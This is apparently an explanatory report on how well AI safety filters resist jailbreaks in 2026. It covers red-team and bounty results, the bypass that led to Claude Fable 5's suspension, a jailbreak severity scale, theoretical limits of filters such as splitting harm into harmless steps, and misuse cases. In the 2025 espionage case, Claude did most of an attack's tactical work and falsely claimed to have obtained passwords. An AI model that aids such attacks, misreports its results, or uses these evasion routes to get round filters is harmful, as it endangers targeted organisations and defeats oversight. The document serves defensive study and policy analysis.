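The test's design may explain part of the result. OpenAI points out that a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was to be expected because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. An attacker who set out to defeat Astra would write different prompts and might do better. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the test.

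A refusal rate can also rise because a model refuses more of everything. The small GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. This is less of a concern for Astra, which OpenAI found generally refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors.

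Persistence matters as well. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. But an attacker also learns from each refusal. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which automated attackers could adapt over a conversation, and it counted the model as safe only if every attempt failed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

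The tests of Astra together with its classifiers are closer to what an attacker would face. Jailbreaks known from earlier models no longer produced working exploits, and neither did systematic variations on them. OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found more jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and added protections against them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but that figure leaves out other parts, so we can't tell whether OpenAI searched less than it did for GPT-5.6.

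Four private firms also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model skilled enough to build exploits. For GPT-5.6, the firms initially looked for jailbreaks that produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI checked the model's remaining skill afterwards. The stricter definition could therefore explain part of the change from "all findings fixed" to "no findings". OpenAI's account of the Astra red-teaming doesn't include a test by AISI, which had defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.

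Independent evidence on Anthropic's later models is also thin. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. If AISI had no early access to Fable 5.1 either, it couldn't look for weaknesses in the safeguards in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's is likewise its own assessment.

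### Why the results can't be ranked

The results for GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Astra can't be ranked because they measure different things. One expert team took six hours to get past GPT-5.5's filters. A large crowd of testers spent more than 1,000 hours in total on Fable 5 without succeeding. Astra's 91.5% isn't a measure of time, and it applies to only one layer of the system.

AISI tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 in six hours and had only partial success against Fable 5 after two days, but it has warned against concluding from this that Fable's filter was stronger. Its testers had a short time to test Fable and spent part of it adapting their methods, so the extra time may be due as much to this preparation as to Anthropic's safeguards. They may also have had different information about each system.

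Comparisons are more reliable when only the protected system changes between tests. In Anthropic's automated test, the same kind of attack succeeded about a tenth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's refusal test shows a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, though the caveat about how OpenAI chose the prompts still applies. Both companies have evidently made their newer products harder to jailbreak. But each used its own tasks, attackers and scoring, so these figures don't show whose filter is better.

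An independent tester could settle the question by giving several teams of similar skill the same attack tasks, information and number of hours on each product, and reporting how many teams failed. Nobody has published such a comparison for these models.

### Is a few hours a lot?

This record may mean that filters now deter most attackers. Anyone can spend ten minutes on an attack, but few people can match several hours of work by some of the best specialists in the world. Someone without their skills or their view of the system might need weeks, or might never succeed. Failed attempts also leave traces, so OpenAI can ban an account that repeatedly asks for forbidden help, and Anthropic can search its stored traffic for jailbreaks.

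The other reading is that a few hours, or even a few weeks, is a small obstacle for a well-funded group. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades". He expected them to slow attackers down but not to stop those with time, money and motivation.

A rough calculation helps to decide between the two. If finding a jailbreak costs $F$ and the attacker can use it $n$ times before the developer blocks it, the cost per use is

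$$\frac{F}{n}$$

Suppose five specialists at $200 an hour need six hours to find a jailbreak, so that $F$ is $6,000. That would put off a curious teenager but not a gang that hopes to extort a million dollars. If better filters make the search take 40 times as long, $F$ rises to $240,000. A gang that could use the jailbreak only once would have to think hard about spending that much. One that could use it in twenty attacks would pay $12,000 for each, still a small part of the expected profit. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the time a jailbreak survives matters as much as the time it takes to find. A universal jailbreak is especially valuable because it can be used on many targets.

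The calculation also assumes that every attacker has to do the search. If one person publishes a working technique, $F$ falls almost to zero for everyone else until the developer reacts. This is why Anthropic's severity scale counts discoverability, and why Anthropic and OpenAI have set up teams to respond to reports at any hour.

The evidence suggests that filters stop casual attackers and hinder moderately skilled ones, as long as working jailbreaks stay private or developers block them quickly. It doesn't support relying on a filter alone against a state or a rich criminal group. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that such an attacker could find a universal jailbreak if it could hire people as skilled as AISI's testers, though it would need more time without AISI's access. The published tests of Fable 5 and Astra show greater resistance, but they were too short or too dependent on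 the developer to rule this out.

### What a fruitless search proves

If testers fail to find a jailbreak, other testers, or the same ones with more time, might still find one, and a single working jailbreak is enough to prove that the filter can be beaten.

We can estimate how much a fruitless search rules out. Suppose testers of a certain skill need $m$ hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that each hour is as likely to produce one as any other. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

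$$e^{-T/m}$$

If $m$ were below about 330 hours, the chance of going 1,000 hours without success would be under 5%, so a value that low is hard to believe. But an average of 330 hours remains possible, and a team of twenty could put in that many hours in about two working days. So even on generous assumptions, the bounty for Fable 5 can't show that a capable team would need more than about two days to find a universal jailbreak.

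The assumptions are generous because they treat every hour as equally useful. Bounty hunters probably spend many hours on ideas that others have already tried. An expert team can combine partial successes, as AISI did when it extended its jailbreak for single questions to work over several steps. The calculation would also need a different $m$ for testers with inside information.

Failed attempts to get past the filters are still some evidence that the filters work. If simple methods worked on Fable 5, testers would almost certainly have found them in 100,000 attempts. Failures are more convincing when the testers are skilled, have good access and have beaten similar systems before. If AISI had several months and the same access it had to GPT-5.6, and still failed, that would be much better evidence than another thousand hours of bounty attempts.

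### Why fixing one jailbreak says little about the next

After a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer usually trains the classifiers or the model to recognise it, then checks that it no longer works. OpenAI, for example, reduced the success rate of one attack on GPT-5.6 from 10% to 0%. This check shows that the developer has dealt with that jailbreak, and perhaps with close variations of it, but not how many others there are.

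OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI found more in the next round. Training a classifier on new examples changes how it handles requests similar to a reported jailbreak, but may not change how it handles requests that look quite different. A classifier has no specific faulty line of code that a patch could remove, as it can in an ordinary program.

To learn whether the supply is running out, a developer could have two teams search separately and compare their findings. If the teams find $a$ and $b$ jailbreaks, and $s$ of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total number is

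$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{s}$$

When two teams search for jailbreaks separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. Suppose each team finds ten jailbreaks. If five are the same, there are probably about 20 in all, and fixing the 15 known ones would remove most of them. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, and fixing the 19 known ones would leave about 81. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easiest jailbreaks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

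The time between discoveries would also be informative. If AISI had needed six hours in one round, sixty in the next and six hundred in the one after, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its fixes were working. OpenAI has not published how long AISI took in each round or how much its testers' findings overlapped.

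## What happened when a bypass was reported in Claude Fable 5?

When testers report a jailbreak, the developer usually fixes it without much publicity. In June 2026, such a report about Claude Fable 5 reached the US government, and a day later the model was offline for everyone. It stayed offline for 19 days, according to the Miami Herald.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

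On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself.

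Two accounts of Friday 12 June give different impressions of how much warning Anthropic had, though both may be accurate. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

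At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Export controls usually limit what a company can supply to other countries, but this order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic already kept the models from foreign adversaries, so the order mainly affected people from allied countries and foreigners living in the US.

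Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

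The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who had been using it. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use the model again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

### What the bypass yielded

Most of what we know about the bypass comes from Anthropic. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

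Anthropic then tested other models, and many less capable ones could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and had yielded only routine defensive work.

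The comparison is good evidence that these flaws were easy to find. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because success at a task every model can do doesn't show how much of the strongest model's ability the technique unlocked. To find that out, Anthropic would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Its published account doesn't include such a test, the number of flaws, or the number of attempts each model needed.

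One outside expert who read Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. She said that Fable had given the kind of help it was meant to give defenders, and that defenders can't keep up with attackers without such help from AI models. Moussouris has long experience of how companies handle reported flaws, but she got the report from Anthropic.

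Her argument is stronger for the flaws than for the exploit code. Anthropic considers it low-risk for a model to find flaws that other models can also find, but it wants the filter to block exploit generation even for known flaws. By that standard the filter failed in one case, although an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku 4.5.

### What worried the government

Officials seem to have worried less about the code Amazon obtained than about the model behind the filter. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

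The order's scope also fits this explanation. It covered Mythos 5, which already had lighter safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so bypassing Fable's filter revealed little about the risk from Mythos. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that the jailbreak raised White House concerns about China's access to the model.

This may be why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not settle the dispute. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, that code isn't a reason to suspend Fable. But Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Amazon's researchers found a way past the filter within days of its release. Officials could reasonably ask what a hostile government might get with more time, which the comparison didn't show.

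A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's reaction. The source said the company should have fixed the problem or paused access, which would have made the order unnecessary, but instead dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials in several calls that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

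Anthropic also objected to the government's standard. It had warned at launch that someone would find narrow jailbreaks, and it argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Someone familiar with the episode told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns* reports that security researchers signed an open letter calling the order dangerous.

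Amazon has said little publicly. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view that the bypass yielded little, but most of it comes from Anthropic. There is too little evidence to judge whether the technique could have led to something worse.

### The replacement classifier

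Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In very few cases, Fable may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would stop a different one. Anthropic also didn't say how many variations it tried. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, verified the figure. Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

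If Anthropic reported that view accurately, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had got past. CAISI's testers work for the Commerce Department, which had sent the order. The order may still have been justified, because a strong filter can have a weakness that matters.

With this improvement, the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The volunteer with the open-source library would have lost access to Fable for 19 days, whatever her nationality, and it would have been more likely to interrupt her after it returned.

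It is less clear how much protection this added. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass, so a blocked user may often have received much the same help from the weaker model.

The new classifier may still have been worthwhile if it stopped someone from developing the technique into one that used Fable's full ability. It also gave the government a specific improvement to cite when it lifted the controls. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, describes a later independent test of four leading models in which Fable 5's safeguards held, while those of two competitors were broken for under $300 each.

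In September, Anthropic opened source-code searches to all users of Fable 5.1, so they could probably now get much of what the June bypass yielded without a bypass. They would still need one to get the exploit code.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute was harder to resolve because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Such disputes are likely to recur. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof does not establish how hard the successful prompts are to find or how much harm they can do, so people still need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

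The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an attempt to do this. It borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

Reviewers score capability gain by comparing the jailbroken model with tools such as scanners, public exploit kits and other models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the model's output either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. It scores lower if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.

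Breadth is zero if the technique works on only one flaw. The score for ease of weaponisation is based on an attacker who already has the technique. It reflects skill with language models but not skill at hacking, which counts under capability gain. Discoverability is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted person has reported it and kept it confidential.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

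The table shows the effect of adding the scores for some invented jailbreaks, assuming that all four criteria run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| public trick, slightly better than existing tools at many tasks | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| the same trick, judged no better than existing tools | 0 | – | – | – | scoring stops at CJS-0 |
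| secret, laborious technique that finds one severe unknown flaw | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The secret technique gets a much lower total than the public trick, although a severe unknown flaw in widely used software could do enormous damage. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise a level when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open finding.

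In the first two rows, changing the capability gain score from 1 to 0 moves the jailbreak from near the top of the range to the bottom, because the other three scores no longer count. That score would have mattered in June. Anthropic found that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing beyond what weaker models offered, which would have made it CJS-0 no matter how easy it was to use. If a reviewer had judged that it gave even a small advantage, the other scores would have counted too.

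### Who sets the baseline?

Capability gain depends on which other tools reviewers compare the jailbroken model with, and when. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the gain drops to zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The decline can also be gradual. Suppose only one jailbroken model can find a flaw in January, a competitor's model can find it with some expert help in March, and a free scanner detects it in June. The capability gain might fall from 4 to 2 and then to 0, even though the jailbroken model gives the same answer each time. A rating should therefore include a date, and reviewers may need to repeat the rating later.

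Somebody also has to choose the tools for the comparison. In June, Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and announced the result. Its choice seems reasonable, since several of the models belonged to competitors and some were far weaker than Fable. But other cases will be harder. Reviewers may have to decide whether to count a competitor's model that gives the same help only after somebody has jailbroken it too.

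If they do count it, the ratings could miss a growing danger. Suppose three developers release equally skilled models with equally weak filters. Jailbreaking one would give attackers nothing they couldn't get by jailbreaking another, so each developer could rate the jailbreak of its own model CJS-0. Yet attackers would have abilities that no developer had offered a year earlier.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm avoids this problem by comparing models with the tools of 2021, so the comparison doesn't become more lenient as the industry advances. A fixed baseline is less useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because after a few years almost everything a model can do will be beyond what the old tools could do. A developer could use a moving baseline to set priorities and a fixed one to track the total risk.

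### Should a developer grade its own failures?

A developer that rates a jailbreak as serious also admits that its safeguards failed. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, think this gives developers a reason to understate severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they report from their own experience that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

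They support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers. They also want each developer to publish its scoring rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let testers appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrules that expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the published statistics should include it. Outsiders could then see whether a developer habitually underrates jailbreaks, even if the techniques had to stay secret.

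As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and alert all affected developers at once. A similar centre, CERT/CC, has coordinated the repair and disclosure of flaws in ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

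To judge whether a jailbreak reveals abilities that other tools lack, an outside grader would need enough access to know what the unprotected model can do. It would also have to store working jailbreaks securely. Government testing centres are obvious candidates. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most advanced models and safeguards, and says it will share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that these partners can test them independently. But the government was also a party to the June dispute, so some companies might prefer a grader that doesn't answer to it.

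The suspension has made it easier to report jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected developers. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers still requires confidentiality, even after Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, since these dangers are no smaller than those from cyber jailbreaks.

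Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it rates. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author has a stake in that project as a founding member, but the concern about trust doesn't depend on choosing OWASP's system as the alternative.

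The newsletter also criticises the scale for ignoring where a jailbroken model is running. A customer-service chatbot can do less damage than an agent that controls a company's servers, even if the same technique works on both. The difference matters a great deal to a company whose own AI system is attacked, but less for the problem Fable's filter addresses, in which an attacker uses a public model against someone else and supplies the other tools himself.

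A government that automatically suspended models above a certain CJS level could also repeat a mistake made with CVSS, particularly while so much depends on one score. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which software flaws to repair first, although the basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

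Anthropic published the scale as a draft and asked for criticism. In September, it used the name of the scale's top level when it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system considers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria. A Forum standard would not belong to Anthropic alone, but the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the standard would rate.

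## What can a filter miss even when it works as designed?

When a jailbreak succeeds, the filter has misclassified a request that a better filter might have classified correctly. Other harmful requests get through because nothing in their text shows that they are harmful, so a larger classifier or more training examples can't fix the problem.

### The same request from a tester and a thief

A classifier can't verify that a tester is authorised, so it can't tell one from a thief who uses the same words. In an invented example, 1,000 people send an identical request for an exploit, and 20 of them are thieves. A filter that reads only the text has to give all 1,000 the same score. It can block 980 honest testers or help 20 thieves, and no amount of training gives it another option. More generally, let $P(x)$ be the share of all requests that have the text $x$, and $p(x)$ the share of people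 sending that text who mean harm. The lowest error rate that any text-only filter can reach is

$$E_{\min} = \sum_x P(x)\,\min\big(p(x),\,1-p(x)\big)$$

Real classifiers make more mistakes than this minimum. Anthropic blocks exploit development for all Fable users, which in this example would mean accepting the 980 mistaken blocks.

Robustness tests don't measure this minimum. They measure how often a filter misses requests that somebody has already labelled as harmful, but not how often the label would depend on who was asking.

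A longer conversation usually contains more clues, such as the name of the target or the contents of a file. But the user supplies most of these clues, and a careful attacker can leave out the revealing ones.

### Harm spread over ordinary steps

A harmful project can also consist of steps that are each harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a user can request permitted parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. The project can then succeed even if the filter classifies every request correctly. Blocking the parts would prevent that, but most people who ask for them have ordinary reasons.

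The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The smaller the parts, the more the user must already know and the less the model contributes. A filter that withholds the overall plan can therefore still stop a novice.

That protection has probably weakened since 2023, because software can now do much of the planning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that publicly available tools reproduce much of the system that a state-sponsored group used for its attacks in 2025.

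### Can a filter judge what a program will do?

Glukhov and colleagues also gave two mathematical reasons why a filter can't reliably judge text by its meaning. One is Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible computer program, whether the program will behave in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

A program could search for a number with some unusual property and delete the user's files if it finds one. The program is harmful only if such a number exists, and mathematicians may not know whether it does. A filter meant to sort all programs into harmful and harmless will get some wrong or never finish.

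The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they note that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, as makers of antivirus software know. Still, antivirus software stops a great deal of malware even though it can't be perfect, which is a reason not to overstate the theorem's importance. Attackers mostly want programs that do something recognisable, so a few undecidable programs don't help them.

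The other argument does apply to real machines and texts of limited length. An answer's meaning can depend on knowledge that the user has and the filter lacks, so an answer that looks harmless may tell that user something forbidden. A filter that reads only answers would have to block all of them to guarantee that no forbidden meaning gets through.

This argument assumes the model can follow any instruction about the form of its answer without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues thought models of the time often couldn't do this, though tools could help. They also noted that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that considers the request as well as the answer, as Anthropic's newer published classifier does. Neither argument includes an estimate of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

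### A filter that is weaker than the model

Filters usually use much less computing power than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there can be a language model for which some harmful prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model. Only the model has enough time to work out the harmful request in such a prompt.

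The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- the filter is much faster than the model;
- the filter has no full access to the model's internal workings while it is in use;
- time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that somebody can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers at once.

Ball and colleagues consider the first assumption realistic. If a filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use the filter instead of the model, and would then need a way to make sure the filter itself was safe.

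Ball and colleagues proved a second theorem, about filters that check a model's answers but have no direct way to measure harm. In some such cases, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Their example of an answer whose harm is hard to measure is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

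Both theorems show only that a bad case exists, not that it is common. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The proof doesn't show that Claude or GPT-6 Astra behaves like that, and an ordinary attacker can't rebuild a company's model so that it does. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for instance, a thief used a flaw once regarded as theoretical to steal more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it gives no estimate of how often real filters fail.

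Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their conclusion doesn't cover detectors that read the model's activations, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's published system and the activation classifiers that OpenAI added for GPT-5.6. Glukhov and colleagues also left such detectors out of their analysis, though they doubted that anyone could guarantee their reliability. The theory gives developers some reason to monitor activations, but it doesn't show that this will work.

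### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers believe they do because certain mathematical problems seem to take a long time to solve. AI systems made unexpected progress on hard problems of this kind in late 2026.

The main proof by Ball and colleagues uses a puzzle based on the same sort of number as RSA, a common encryption method. The number is the product of two large primes, and the puzzle's security depends on how hard those primes are to find. A large enough quantum computer could find them. Ball and colleagues also mention newer puzzles based on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers.

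The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has little bearing on either puzzle. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with its size, and the filtering theorems don't assume this. Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that followed a month later. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's method is faster than trying every possibility only for problems with more than $10^{10000}$ variables.

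Anthropic's work on lattices, the regular grids of points behind LWE, is more relevant. On 30 November it published a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that two structured versions of LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the attack is impractical. He added that the general version apparently hasn't been broken. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the result doesn't weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. She co-wrote the filtering theorems and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

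There is more doubt about RSA. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't say which. Outsiders have tried to work it out from an advisory by the US National Security Agency:

- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the weakness probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of methods, and that RSA might be fine for the time being.
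- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because earlier guidance already recommended the methods that the advisory still allows.
- Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

No published result breaks the assumption behind the main theorem, though the RSA version looks less secure than it did when Ball and colleagues wrote. If someone broke every time-lock puzzle, the theorem would rest on a false assumption, but filters wouldn't get better, because a hired tester and a thief could still send the same request.

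### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-documented case, the attackers relied on missing context rather than advanced mathematics. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

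The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and Claude could not check this. Each task they gave it also looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 because its activity had gone on for so long. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities, and later improved its cyber classifiers. Anthropic didn't disclose when the campaign began, so we can't tell how long detection took, but some intrusions had already succeeded when it detected the campaign.

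Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so they had to check its results. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's next collection of cases covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In every case, it banned the accounts involved, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

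One case involved espionage that Anthropic links to the Russian state. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The operator used AI at every stage, including to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic evidently closed the accounts only after a great deal of damage.

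In other cases, Anthropic suspects the criminals belonged to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes days can't prevent an attack that fast, but it may prevent later ones.

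The same criminals stole a victim's API key, the secret code that identifies a company's software to Anthropic, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's records would have shown a genuine customer, so an identity check at sign-up would not have prevented this.

All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and says the safeguards on those two models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. This is encouraging, but Fable was public for only about two months of the period. Attackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards, in which case Fable's filters kept them from using Fable but didn't stop the attacks.

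### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports describe only the misuse that somebody noticed. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts could be 90% of a total of about 920, or 10% of more than 8,000.

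About two-thirds of the banned accounts, roughly 560, had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. Most attackers may want this kind of help from a model, or it may be the easiest misuse to detect, since a request for malware is much more revealing than a series of ordinary requests. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. If an attacker does one step with Claude and the next with a competitor's model, each company has only part of the evidence.

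A developer could estimate how much its monitoring misses by having authorised testers run mock campaigns from ordinary accounts, against targets set up for the purpose, without warning the investigators. The share of campaigns the investigators found, and how quickly they found them, would measure the monitoring better than the number of bans.

### What a longer view adds

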